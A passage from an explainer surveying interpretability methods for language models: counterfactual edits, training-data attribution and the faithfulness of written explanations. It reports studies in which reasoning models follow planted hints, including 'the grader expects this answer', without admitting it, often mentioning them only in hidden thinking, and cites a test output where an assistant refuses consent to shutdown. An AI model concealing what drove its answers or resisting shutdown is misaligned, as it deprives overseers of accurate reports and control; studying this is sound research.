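It then runs the explained model on the paraphrases until the prediction changes or the similarity falls below a threshold. Ribeiro and colleagues chose the threshold, 0.0008, to fit crowd workers' judgements of which paraphrases kept the meaning. A paraphrase can thus be 1,250 times less probable than the unchanged sentence and still count as equivalent. (The survey gives the threshold as 0.8, which would be far stricter.)

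SEA generates paraphrases without using the explained model, so it would propose the same ones for any other model. The explained model's predictions only determine which paraphrases are kept. This method needs no access to gradients and finds ordinary wording that causes errors. For example, a model that answers questions about pictures changed its answer from pink to green when "What color is the tray?" became "What colour is the tray?"

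Ribeiro and colleagues compared SEA with crowd workers, who had ten tries at rewriting each sentence to fool a film-review classifier. Other workers then judged whether the meaning had survived. SEA's top-scoring paraphrase succeeded in 26% of comparisons and the workers' own rewrites in 25%. When workers picked the best of SEA's top five instead, the rate rose to 33%, which suggests that the similarity score often ranks a bad paraphrase above a good one. Ribeiro and colleagues contrast the 33% with about 1.6% for word-level HotFlip, but the classifiers were different and SEA had human help. (They also generalised these paraphrases into replacement rules, called SEARs.)

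Neither method lets the user choose what kind of weakness to look for. Madsen and colleagues observe that a search might turn up that replacing "unpredictable" with "unforeseeable" flips the prediction, when the user would much rather know that changing "women's chess club" to "men's chess club" also flips it.

### Searching for counterfactuals

*Polyjuice* (Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2021) generates edited versions of a sentence first and only then runs the model being explained on them. Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2, an early text generator, on about 186,000 pairs of similar sentences. A user can request a type of change, such as negation or deletion, and can leave blanks to show where the change should go. The program discards edits that are much less likely than the original text, according to GPT-2.

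Polyjuice uses the explained model to choose which edits to show. It estimates from SHAP scores how much each edit should change the prediction, runs the model, and picks the edits that most contradict the estimate. In one example, the model was 98% sure that two questions about helping a depressed friend were duplicates. SHAP gave "friend" little weight, but replacing it with "woman" flipped the prediction. Replacing "in depression" with "suicidal" made no difference, even though SHAP gave "in depression" a lot of weight.

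Polyjuice uses "counterfactual" more loosely than the survey does, and some of its most useful edits don't flip the prediction. For instance, it can change "It is great for kids" to "It is great for no one". If a classifier still predicts positive, it has made a mistake. That edit is neither an adversarial example nor a counterfactual by the survey's definitions, because the prediction stays the same even though the correct label changes.

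Wu and colleagues tested Polyjuice's selected edits on 13 graduate students who had experience with model explanations. The students saw an input, its prediction and its SHAP scores, then tried about six edits of their own and saw the results. They wrongly predicted the model's output on 45% of the selected edits, which is close to guessing. Polyjuice had picked those edits because they contradicted the SHAP scores the students had just read, so a high error rate was likely. The result is good evidence that highlights leave out a lot, but it doesn't show that seeing the edits would have helped the students predict the model's output on other inputs.

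Madsen and colleagues doubt Polyjuice's faithfulness because the explained model only filters edits that a separate generator writes. Each edit shown with its prediction still accurately reports the model's behavior, but coverage is limited to the edits the generator produces. *TIGTEC* (2023) adds that Polyjuice needs existing pairs of originals and counterfactuals to learn from, which many tasks don't have.

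MiCE, the method from Ross and colleagues, gives the explained model more influence. It has two stages:

1. Train an editor. The program masks the words with the largest gradients in the explained model, puts the label in front of the text, and trains T5, a model that can fill gaps, to restore the missing words.
2. Search for an edit. The program masks high-gradient words in the input, puts the opposite label in front, and has the editor fill the gaps in 15 ways. The explained model scores each result by how probable it now finds the opposite label.

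A binary search adjusts how much text to mask, between 0% and 55%, and a beam search keeps the three best attempts for the next round. The search stops once the prediction flips. In the invented review, masking one word in five would remove "unfulfilling", which has the largest gradient. Given "handsome but ___ suspense drama" and the label "positive", the editor might write "gripping", and the score would rise to 2.

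| Task | Predictions flipped | Size of edit, as a share of the original words |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 100% | 17% |
| Newsgroup topics | 99% | 26% |
| Reading comprehension | 92% | 33% |

The gradients helped. When Ross and colleagues trained the editor on randomly masked words instead, edits to film reviews grew to 26% of the words, and the flip rate on reading comprehension fell to 80%. The simplest kind of highlighting also relies on gradients and has known faults, but here gradients only suggest where to edit. The model being explained then checks every candidate edit, so a bad suggestion makes the search longer or the edit bigger, but any reported flip is still real.

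Ross and colleagues acknowledge that MiCE doesn't guarantee that every change in an edit is needed. When a sixth of a review is rewritten, a reader knows that the whole edit flips the prediction, but not which changes were necessary. The search is also slow, at about 15 seconds per film review.

### Natural edits and the model's boundary

A classifier's decision boundary separates the inputs that get one prediction from those that get another. Ideally, an edit would cross that boundary with the smallest possible change and also read like something a person might write, but these aims can conflict. "Handsome but fulfilling suspense drama" is a minimal edit for the invented classifier, but it sounds odd because "but" leads the reader to expect a criticism. A fluent editor would probably write "handsome and fulfilling". Both versions score 2, so changing "but" to "and" had no effect on the score,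 yet a reader could easily conclude that "but" had counted against the film.

If edits don't have to be natural text, a model may react to them only because they are unfamiliar. It may react to "mooP" because it has never seen the string, just as it may react to the gaps in a deletion test. People may also write less natural text when they aim for surprising predictions. When Wu and colleagues asked two graduate students to write edits that would produce such predictions, a rater judged 85% of the results to be plausible writing by a native speaker, against 95% for Polyjuice's selection.

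Fluency and small size do not always conflict. On film reviews, training MiCE's editor for the task made its edits more fluent and cut their average size by more than half. But an edit that looks human may change different words than a person would. Ross and colleagues compared MiCE's edits with people's edits to 76 reviews. The edits were similar in size, but MiCE changed only about 30% of the words that people had changed.

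One of MiCE's edits shows why that difference can be useful. A review praised a film's acting and characters and ended with "7/10". MiCE changed only the rating, to "4/10", and the prediction became negative. Among 902 very small edits, Ross and colleagues found that MiCE removed high ratings and inserted low ones unusually often to make a prediction negative. The model had apparently learned to rely on the rating and could ignore the rest of the review. A person asked to make the review negative would probably have rewritten the praise and missed the model's reliance on the rating.

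Whether that edit is a counterfactual is debatable. Most of the text is still enthusiastic, so many readers would call the edited review positive, which would make it an adversarial example. MiCE doesn't check whether the correct label changes. The more closely a search follows the model's decision boundary, the less reason there is to expect the correct label to change where the model's prediction does.

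### Models that write their own counterfactuals

A chatbot can edit the input itself, without a separate editor. A user can ask the model for a prediction, ask it to change the input so that it would have answered differently, and then submit the edited input in a new conversation. Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025), in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, reported that language models sometimes struggled to produce such edits, and that their predictions on the edited inputs often disagreed with their counterfactual reasoning.

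Model size makes a large difference. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, tested ten open models on film reviews and on judging whether one sentence follows from another. The table gives the share of edits that changed the model's own answer, using their plainest prompt:

| Model (weights) | Film reviews | Does one sentence follow from another? |
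|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 3% | 22% |
| Llama 3B | 44% | 21% |
| Llama 8B | 80% | 65% |
| Llama 70B | 82% | 87% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 17% | 53% |
| Qwen 3B | 22% | 55% |
| Qwen 7B | 65% | 80% |
| Qwen 14B | 81% | 84% |
| Qwen 32B | 92% | 95% |
| Qwen 72B | 94% | 94% |

Kalyvas and colleagues interpret this as larger models getting better at locating the evidence behind their own decisions. A simpler possible explanation is that larger models read better. Anyone who reads well can turn a negative review into a positive one, and any good classifier will then call it positive, so a high flip rate on film reviews requires no self-knowledge. Comparing these edits with edits written by a different model would help to separate the two explanations, but the experiment did not do this.

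Kalyvas and colleagues also had the model list the words that caused its answer and then edit only those. This gave the edits closest to the original text in 15 of 20 settings, and the best match with words that people had marked as evidence in 15. They conclude that it made the edits less faithful, but their figures are mixed. Compared with the plain prompt, the flip rate rose in 11 settings, and it fell in nine, including all six with the three largest Qwen models.

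High similarity to the original doesn't show that an edit is minimal, because a smaller edit might have worked, and nobody can check every alternative in free text. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, avoided this problem by using inputs simple enough to list completely. In one task, models used only a person's age and education to predict whether that person earned more than $50,000, which gave 1,920 possible people. Mayne and colleagues described each person in words and recorded the model's answer, which let them map its entire decision boundary. They did the same for house prices and heart disease, with four features each, and tested seven models, including GPT-4.1, o3 and Claude Sonnet 3.7.

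When the prompt only asked for a counterfactual, the edits usually flipped the answer but changed the input far more than necessary. OpenAI's o3 flipped its answer every time on all three tasks, but its edits overshot the nearest successful edit by 16%, 42% and 50% of the largest possible distance. Asked what would make a house worth more than $1.5 million, it chose the largest allowed house in 46% of cases. Such an answer is correct, but it gives almost no information about where the model's threshold lies.

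Asking for the smallest possible edit caused the opposite failure. On the income task, the average success rate fell from 97% to 36% because most edits were too small to cross the boundary. Averaged over all models and tasks, the share of exactly minimal edits rose only from 2.9% to 14.9%. Mayne and colleagues tried rewording the prompt and changing the distance measure with Llama 3.3 70B, but neither removed the problem.

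These failures could cause harm in a setting like medicine. Suppose a model rates a patient with a blood pressure of 135 as high risk and would switch to low risk at 125. An overshooting explanation might give a target of 100, which is needlessly strict. An undershooting one might give 132, which the patient could reach without changing the prediction.

Mayne and colleagues ruled out unstable answers as the cause, since 91% of the failed edits they examined in Llama still failed under all 50 rewordings of the income question. Poor arithmetic couldn't fully explain the failures either, because o3 identified the nearest of four candidates every time in a separate test. In 30 samples of written reasoning from a DeepSeek model, they found no attempt to work out what the model itself would answer, and the reasoning often referred to the classifier as if it were another system. Telling the model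 to predict its own answers raised its success rate only from 21% to 23%. Mayne and colleagues suggest that ordinary training never rewards a model for predicting how it would behave in a separate conversation.

The high flip rates on film reviews are compatible with this. Kalyvas and colleagues also asked for minimal edits, but replacing "dull" with "engaging" probably moves a review far past the decision boundary, even though the change looks small. When the model edits a number, such as an age or a house size, it can stop just short of the boundary. Both studies used models from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better, although Mayne and colleagues saw no clear link between a model's general ability and its results.

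A user can check whether an edit flips the prediction by running the model once more on the edited text. An edit that changes more than necessary still passes this check, and finding a smaller one takes repeated queries to the model, as in MiCE's search.

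## Training examples that shaped a prediction

Training data attribution is used to find which training examples would have changed the model's output if developers had left them out, whereas counterfactual methods change the input and keep the model fixed. It produces a list of training texts with scores. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) gives the usual interpretation, which is that the model would be less confident in its prediction without a positively scored example and more confident without a negatively scored one.

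Searching the training data for similar text doesn't show which examples shaped a prediction, because the search doesn't use the model and returns the same list for every model trained on the same data. For "handsome but unfulfilling suspense drama", it might return other reviews of suspense dramas, though neither "suspense" nor "drama" affects the invented classifier. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) compares two image classifiers that both correctly recognised a fish. For the simpler classifier, the training images that mattered were those that looked like the test image, while some of the most helpful images for the other, a neural network, were of dogs.

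### The influence-function estimate

The direct way to test how a training example shaped a prediction is to delete the example, retrain the model and compare the two predictions. Testing every example this way takes as many training runs as there are examples, so Koh and Liang used the influence function, an approximation from statistics that needs no retraining.

Let θ be the model's weights and L(z, θ) its loss on training example z. Training looks for the θ that minimises R, the average loss over all n examples, and at that minimum the gradient of R is zero. If z now gets a small extra weight ε, the minimum moves by some amount Δ, and the gradient must be zero at the new place too:

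∇R(θ + Δ) + ε∇L(z, θ + Δ) = 0

For a small move, the gradient of R changes by about HΔ. H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that measures how sharply R curves in each direction. Expanding both terms gives

(H + ε∇²L(z, θ)) Δ ≈ −ε∇L(z, θ)

where ∇²L is the curvature of the loss on z alone. The method drops this part because it multiplies two small numbers, ε and Δ. That leaves Δ ≈ −εH⁻¹∇L(z, θ), and removing z corresponds to ε = −1/n. Multiplying by the gradient of the loss on the test item turns the change in weights into a change in that loss:

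change in test loss ≈ (1/n) × ∇L(test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

The gradient on the training item is large when the model fits that item badly, so outliers and mislabeled items tend to get high scores. The inverse Hessian increases the effect in directions where changing the model's parameters raises the loss on the other examples only slightly. The gradient on the test item determines whether the resulting parameter change helps or hurts this prediction.

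For example, suppose a model has one parameter, θ, fitted to the values 1, 2 and 6 with loss ½(z − θ)². The best fit is their mean, 3. The gradient for 6 is 3 − 6 = −3 and the Hessian is 1, so removing 6 should change θ by ⅓ × (−3) = −1. The actual change is −1.5, because the mean of 1 and 2 is 1.5. The table also shows the effect on a test item with the value 5, whose gradient is 3 − 5 = −2.

| Removed | Change in θ, estimated | Change in θ, actual | Change in test loss, estimated | Change in test loss, actual |
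|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.67 | +1 | −1.33 | −1.5 |
| 2 | +0.33 | +0.5 | −0.67 | −0.88 |
| 6 | −1 | −1.5 | +2 | +4.13 |

The estimates for θ are too small because they use the curvature of all three examples, although removing one takes away a third of it. Correcting for this makes the curvature 1 − ⅓ = ⅔, and −1 divided by ⅔ is exactly −1.5. The error shrinks as the data grow, and for the mean of 1,000 numbers the estimate would be off by 0.1%. The estimates for the test loss have a second source of error, because the formula treats a curve as a straight line. The estimates still put the three examples in the right order.

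### Why neural networks add error

The average loss in this example is convex, meaning it is shaped like a bowl with one lowest point that every training run will find. A neural network's loss usually has many low points, and developers tend to stop training before the model reaches any of them. The Hessian may then have zero or negative curvature in some directions, which makes the formula invalid. The standard fix, called damping, adds a constant to the curvature in every direction. Software also has to approximate the Hessian of a large model, because a model with a billion weights has a Hessian with 10¹⁸ entries.

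Koh and Liang found a correlation of 0.86 between predicted and actual changes in loss for an image network that had not finished training. But the network had only 2,616 weights, they checked only the 100 examples with the highest estimated influence, and they retrained from the existing weights, not from scratch.

*If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) divides the error in influence estimates into five parts and finds that three account for most of it. First, retraining from scratch can end at a different low point of the loss. Second, damping keeps the estimated weights close to the old ones. Third, if the model had not finished training, some of the change after retraining comes from the extra training, not from the missing example. On five networks that read handwritten digits, the rank correlation between the estimates and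 retraining from scratch was between −0.08 and 0.12, so the estimates were practically useless for predicting the effect of retraining from scratch.

The same estimates had rank correlations of 0.52 to 0.99 with the effect of removing an example while penalising changes to the weights and to the model's other predictions. Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions accurately estimate a different quantity from the one people usually have in mind. This is a fair defence if the aim is to find odd training examples, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know what the model would have output had it never been trained on a particular text.

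### TracIn and representer points

TracIn, from Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, avoids the Hessian by following the training run. Each time the model trains on example z, the loss on the test item goes up or down a little, and TracIn adds up these changes. In practice it estimates them from a few saved copies of the model, called checkpoints:

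TracIn(z, test) = Σ ηᵢ ∇L(z, θᵢ) · ∇L(test, θᵢ)

where θᵢ are the weights at checkpoint i and ηᵢ is the size of the training steps at that point. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) calls TracIn the integrated gradients of training examples, because it too divides a total change among the contributions along a path.

The credit TracIn gives a training example can differ from the effect of removing that example. Suppose θ starts at 0 and moves halfway towards 1, then halfway towards 2, then halfway towards 6. The first step cuts the loss on the test value 5 from 12.5 to 10.13, so the exact version of TracIn gives the example 1 a credit of 2.38. Without that example, the final loss would have been 1.13 instead of 0.95, because the later steps would have made up most of the difference. Garima and colleagues see an advantage in crediting steps when the data contain near-copies. Deleting one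 copy may change nothing, so measuring influence by removal gives every copy a value near zero, even if the model learned its answer from them together. TracIn requires developers to have kept the checkpoints.

Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, instead write the model's score for a class as a sum with one term for each training example. Each term is the similarity between the example and the test item in the network's last layer of activations, multiplied by a weight that is large when the model fits the example badly. The sum is exact only if the final layer was trained to a precise stopping point with a penalty on large weights. For an existing model, Yeh and colleagues refit that layer to imitate the original, which took under a minute for one image network. The method is fast, but it does not show what the earlier layers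 learned from each example, and Garima and colleagues object that the refitted model may not be faithful to the original.

### Planted errors and retraining

Researchers most often validate influence methods by deliberately corrupting some training labels. They train a model on the corrupted data, rank the examples by each one's influence on its own loss, and count how many bad labels a person would find by checking from the top. Koh and Liang flipped 10% of the labels in a set of spam emails, and ranking the emails with influence functions revealed the errors faster than ranking them by highest loss. When Garima and colleagues mislabelled 10% of a set of small photographs, TracIn put over 80% of the errors in the first fifth of its ranking, while influence functions and representer points put fewer than half there.

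This is a practical way to clean data, but Madsen and colleagues point out that it measures a training example's influence on itself. Explaining a prediction requires measuring the example's influence on a different text.

Removing the top-ranked examples and retraining the model addresses the original question more directly. Madsen and colleagues describe such a test on BERT, a language model used for classification. Removing the most influential 10% of the training data hurt its performance significantly more than removing a random 10% or the least influential 10%. The top group evidently mattered as a whole, but this doesn't confirm any individual example's score.

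A stricter test, the linear datamodeling score, also checks the sizes of the predictions, at least in rank order. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) defines it as the correlation between the attribution method's predictions and the results of retraining on many random subsets of the training data. Most methods predict the effect of a subset by adding up individual scores, which can fail. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) describes a case with four groups of data, where the model succeeds if it was trained on group 1 or 2 and also on group 3 or 4. Removing any one group has no effect, so all four have an individual influence of zero, but removing groups 1 and 2 together makes the model fail.

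### Large language models

In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), Grosse, Bae and colleagues applied the method to models with up to 52 billion weights, using a compact approximation of the Hessian. In a model with 810 million weights, the influential texts mostly shared words with the output, while in the largest model they often shared only a theme. But the researchers tested their estimates against the substitute quantity that Bae and colleagues had proposed, not against the results of retraining.

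*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) computes influence exactly and matches the results of retraining much more closely. The method works backwards through every step of the training run to find how the output would respond to a small change in how heavily each example is weighted. Ilyas and Engstrom also fixed the model's starting weights and the order of the data, so that only the choice of data could change the result. The method therefore predicts how this particular model would have turned out, rather than how a newly trained one would turn out on average. They tested it by fine-tuning Gemma-2B, a model with about two billion weights, with random 1% subsets of the fine-tuning data removed. The predicted and actual losses had a rank correlation of 0.97, while older methods did no better than guessing.

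That result largely settles whether accurate attribution is possible for a language model, but the method requires a lot of computation and smooth training. According to *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026), the backward computation takes about as much work as training and must be repeated for each output to be explained. Training is smooth when small changes to the data have small and regular effects. Ilyas and Engstrom say that many standard training procedures are not smooth, though developers can often adapt them. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) also found that the validity of the attributions depends on the training recipe. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which estimates from approximations that need less computation corresponded only weakly to the effects of reweighting or filtering data.

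Pretraining, in which a model learns from a huge general collection of text, is harder to check because few groups can afford to repeat it. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) repeated pretraining in *Under the Influence*, using small models trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens. They removed all the sentences they could find with a certain property, such as a grammatical construction or a mention of a particular fact, and trained a second model without them. They took test items that only the original model got right and checked whether three approximate methods ranked the removed sentences highly.

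With the best method for each property, up to 86% of the ten top-ranked sentences had the right construction for phrases like "there are few cars", but only 30% did for reflexives like "the boy hurt himself". For facts, the share was at most 35%. In a model trained on Wikipedia, 66% of the top sentences for a fact such as "Paris is the capital of France" mentioned only one of the two names, and only 19% mentioned both. Fragments without a verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23.", were also common. Sindlinger and colleagues blame these on a rescaling step that favours very short texts.

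Not all of these sentences are errors. Removing the texts about each fact lowered the Wikipedia model's accuracy on the facts its data covered only from 20.5% to 17.3%, so the model must have got many of its right answers from less direct evidence. Similarly, "The boy hurt his knee" may help a model learn "the boy hurt himself". According to Sindlinger and colleagues, Dai and colleagues tested this for 15 grammatical phenomena and found that removing influential sentences that lacked the construction did more damage than removing random ones.

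Keyword search may be better than influence methods at finding text that states a fact. Sindlinger and colleagues report that it beat an influence method at this task in earlier work by Chang and colleagues. Ruis and colleagues, studying models with 7 and 35 billion weights, found documents supporting a fact among the 500 most influential in only 30–55% of cases. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) describes this as a gap between the texts that cause an answer and the texts that state it, which narrows as models grow.

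### Reading a list without reasons

If the scores are accurate, the model would have been less sure of its answer without the listed texts, but the reader still has to guess what about those texts mattered. Garima and colleagues explained how a classifier handled an encyclopedia entry on Manuel Azaña, a Spanish president. The three training texts that pushed hardest against the correct label, "office holder", were about a poet and a pop singer who were also politicians, and a musician whose father was a politician. All three were labeled "artist". They may have taught the model to associate politics with artists, but they are also all short biographies that give a date of birth, and one score for a whole text can't separate these explanations.

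Koh and Liang got further with a model that predicted whether patients would return to hospital. They had removed most of the children from the training data, leaving four, three of whom had returned. When the model then misjudged a child, those four had 30 to 40 times as much influence as any other patient. Koh and Liang then calculated how that influence would change if they altered each feature of the four records, and the feature marking the patient as a child stood out. The influential examples did lead to the reason for this error, but only with the second calculation, and the researchers had created the problem themselves.

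Texts missing from a short list of top influences may still have mattered. Grosse and colleagues found that influence was spread over many texts, and they could search only a fraction of the training data. In one test output, an AI assistant refused to consent to being shut down. The most influential text they found for the largest model was a science-fiction scene in which a ship's computer, Hal, doesn't want its crew to leave. They suggest from cases like this that such replies come from imitation rather than sophisticated planning. The list is consistent with that interpretation, but they computed it for the model before it was fine-tuned as an assistant, so it could not show what fine-tuning contributed.

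## Written explanations of a model's answers

A sentence can state how words relate to each other, which separate scores for each word cannot. One sentence can explain the invented classifier's prediction: "The prediction is negative because 'but' makes 'unfulfilling' outweigh 'handsome'." But a sentence can also cite reasons that play no part in the calculation. "The prediction is negative because a suspense drama has to be satisfying" sounds more like something a film critic would say, but it is false because "suspense" and "drama" have no effect on the score.

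Someone who believed the false sentence would expect the genre to affect the model's answer and the word "but" to have no effect. The wording of the two sentences doesn't show which is true, so it helps to know where each sentence came from and what connects it to the model's computation.

### A separate model trained on human reasons

The survey's example of a written explanation is CAGE (Commonsense Auto-Generated Explanations), which Rajani, McCann and colleagues introduced in *Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning* (2019). They showed crowd workers multiple-choice questions with the correct answers and asked why each answer was the best one. They then trained GPT, an early text generator, to write similar reasons. One version was given only the question and the choices, followed by "commonsense says". The other was also given an answer, followed by "because",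 so it could be used to justify an answer that another model had already given.

Madsen and colleagues point out in their survey that this answer is the only link between CAGE and the model being explained. Two models that chose the same answer for different reasons would get the same explanation. Even this link was weak. Rajani and colleagues found that the reasons were often identical whether or not the generator had seen the answer, or differed only in word order or in which choice they named. People who read only the reason, without the question, guessed the answer 42% of the time in both versions. (Reasons written by people did little better, at 52%.)

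In the survey's hypothetical example, CAGE writes "it is important to feel for characters" about a review that reads "we never feel anything for these characters". This is reasonable as a remark about films but not as an explanation of a classifier. Jacovi and Goldberg warned about this problem, which arises here because CAGE learned only from reasons that people had written.

CAGE worked better as a way to improve answers. Rajani and colleagues gave a second model, BERT, each question along with an explanation written without access to the answer. Accuracy rose from 64% to 73% on questions with three choices, though it fell by a point on a harder version with five. Here the explanation was part of the model's input, so it could influence the prediction. When the researchers rewrote the explanations for 50 questions to be misleading, accuracy dropped from 60% to 30%.

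### A model's account of its own answer

A chatbot can write an explanation of its own answer. An explanation written after the answer is called a post-hoc self-explanation, while steps written out before the answer are called a chain of thought. Reasoning models are trained to write long chains of thought, or "thinking", which are separate from the reply meant for the user.

When one network both answers and explains, the explanation is more closely connected to the answer than in CAGE. The model can use activations from answering when it generates the explanation, although it may just write what a person would find convincing. A chain of thought adds another connection, because the model's steps are part of the input when it generates the answer. But the question is also part of that input, so the model may reach the answer without using the steps.

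A written explanation can be connected to a model's answer in two ways, which need different tests. In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) distinguish explanatory faithfulness from causal faithfulness. Explanatory faithfulness is whether the text reflects how the model decided, and causal faithfulness is whether the answer depends on the text. Only explanatory faithfulness applies to a reason written after the answer, because that reason cannot have caused the answer.

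### Sentences made from attribution scores

Developers can also use an attribution method to score how much each part of the input mattered, and use a language model only to put the scores into words. *From Feature Importance to Natural Language Explanations Using LLMs with RAG* (Tekkesinoglu and Kunze, 2024) does this for a model that recognises street scenes. In the paper's example, the model gives a photograph a 52% probability of showing a parking lot. A program removes one kind of object at a time, records the new probability and converts it into an importance score from 0 to 10. A language model then answers the user's questions from a table of these results. Removing the cars cuts the probability to 17%, so cars score 10 and the language model can name them as the main reason.

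Each claim can then be traced to a measurement, but the sentences inherit any faults in the scores. Removing the driveways raised the probability to 76%, so they were strong evidence against a parking lot. They nevertheless scored 0, because the formula ranks objects by how low the probability falls without them. The fence scored 4, although removing it changed nothing. A language model that relied on the scores alone could tell the user that the fence mattered more than the driveways. (The table also lists the probabilities, so a careful writer could avoid this mistake.)

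The same thing can happen with the invented classifier, because its Shapley values rank "but" last. A template that names the top two words would produce "The model relied mainly on 'handsome' and 'unfulfilling'", which reports the scores correctly but omits the word that decides the outcome.

### Planting a hint

One way to test a self-explanation is to add something to the prompt that changes the answer, then check whether the explanation mentions it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) ran this test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, using 498 multiple-choice questions. Each model answered every question once without a hint and once with each of six hints, all pointing to the same wrong answer. Young counted a hint as influential if the model switched to that answer, and used Claude Sonnet 4 to judge whether the chain of thought acknowledged relying on the hint.

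| Hint | Times it changed the answer | Share acknowledged |
|---|---|---|
| "You chose this answer in an earlier conversation" | 650 | 36% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 54% |
| Hidden tags list this as the answer | 1,531 | 70% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 78% |
| Someone got this answer by unauthorised access | 3,232 | 79% |

(The sixth hint moved the wrong answer to the top of the list and added no text, so Young left it out of this comparison.)

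Overall, the models acknowledged the hint in 70% of cases, with rates from 40% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 90% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained little of the difference. OLMo-3.1-32B-Think and QwQ-32B both have 32 billion weights, but their rates were 81% and 56%.

In some of the cases where the explanation doesn't mention the hint, the hint may not have influenced the answer. A model that is unsure of its answer may switch to the hinted one by chance. These chance switches would make up a larger share of the 650 cases in the first row than of the 3,232 in the last, which could account for part of the gap between the two rows.

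The rates also depend on what counts as acknowledging a hint. Young's alternative method looked for telltale phrases first and used a panel of three models for the remaining cases. It gave an overall rate of 83%, and 97% for the professor hint, where Claude Sonnet 4's judgments had given 54%. A chain of thought can mention the professor without acknowledging that the professor's opinion determined the answer. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) showed with the same data that the choice of method could even reverse rankings. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first by one method and seventh by the other. Comparing rates from different studies is therefore risky.

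Most users read only the final reply, which is much less informative than the thinking. A simple keyword search found mentions of the hint in the thinking in about 88% of cases, but in the reply in only 29%. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 influenced answers from 12 open-weight models and found that 55% acknowledged the hint only in the thinking, while 12% did not acknowledge it at all.

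### Predicting the model's next answer

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* argues that hint tests stop working once the hints no longer mislead models, and that researchers should measure simulatability instead. For example, a model reads a description of a patient, judges whether the patient has heart disease, and explains why. Other models then predict its verdict on a new patient who differs from the first in at most two features.

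The researchers measure the gain in accuracy as a share of the largest possible gain:

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If an explanation raises accuracy from 80% to 86%, the normalised gain is 0.06/0.2, or 30%. Self-explanations produced gains of 11% to 37% across 7,000 pairs of questions and 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They helped most on diabetes (43%) and least on moral dilemmas about self-driving cars (6%).

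Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictor models got the new answer wrong after reading them. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue straight into four men when it could have swerved into four women, and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, it swerved into the men, so the principle, though reasonable, evidently hadn't decided the first case.

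Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, used a similar test to compare self-explanations with prose made from attribution scores. Three small open models answered questions about Wikipedia passages. A judge model, GPT-5-mini, then predicted each model's answer to another question about the same passage. The table gives the change in the judge's accuracy, in percentage points, when it also saw an explanation of the first answer:

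| Explanation | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template naming the top-scoring sentence | +16.9 | +9.9 | +14.7 |
| Template naming the top-scoring word | −0.3 | −1.1 | +0.6 |
| Attribution results reworded by a language model | +1.7 | +2.2 | +2.4 |
| Self-explanation written after the answer | +3.2 | +2.8 | +4.5 |
| Chain of thought | +24.0 | +18.4 | +22.3 |

The stilted template did much better than the fluent rewording, so a well-written explanation isn't necessarily a useful one. The chain of thought did best, but much of its benefit had little to do with the model that wrote it. Llama's reasoning raised accuracy by 24 points when the judge was predicting Llama's answers, and by an average of 18 points when the judge was predicting those of the other two models. In one example, the judge had to predict an answer about when the "Office of Eastern Medicine" was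 founded. The chain of thought included the fact that the passage mentions no such office, which helps predict any competent reader's answer.

Both experiments used language models as the predictors. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), also by Hong and Roth, adds human users, and *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* describes its results as positive.

### Corrupting the written reasoning

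Researchers can also alter a chain of thought and let the model continue from there. Suppose a chatbot works through the invented formula in writing: 2 for "handsome", −1 for "unfulfilling", and −2 for the combination with "but", so the review is negative. If a researcher changes the −2 to 0, the total becomes 1 and the answer should change to positive. If the chatbot still answers "negative", either it did not need the written steps or it corrected the error without mentioning it.

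The test is clearest when every edit has one correct consequence. *Breaking the Chain* (2026) therefore uses tasks where a fixed rule turns the intermediate steps into a decision, such as adding up the items on a marking rubric. It also replaces the model's incorrect steps with correct ones to see whether the decision changes to match. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) counts an effect only when the answer changes to the value that the altered steps imply. A fall in accuracy alone would be weaker evidence, because a strange edit might just confuse the model.

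How much the steps matter seems to depend on the task. According to Young, Lanham and colleagues shortened and paraphrased the reasoning of Claude models and inserted mistakes into it, and found that the reasoning's effect on the answer varied substantially between tasks. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), which also inserts errors, links this effect to the task's difficulty. This is plausible, since a model needs written steps less for a question it can answer at once.

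A chain of thought can pass this test and still fail the hint test. A hint may steer the steps towards a wrong answer, and the steps may produce that answer without any mention of the hint. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that leaving out the hint does not by itself make such reasoning unfaithful. That is fair if the question is whether the model used its written steps, but an explanation of why it gave a wrong answer still needs to include the hint.

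### Training for faithful explanations

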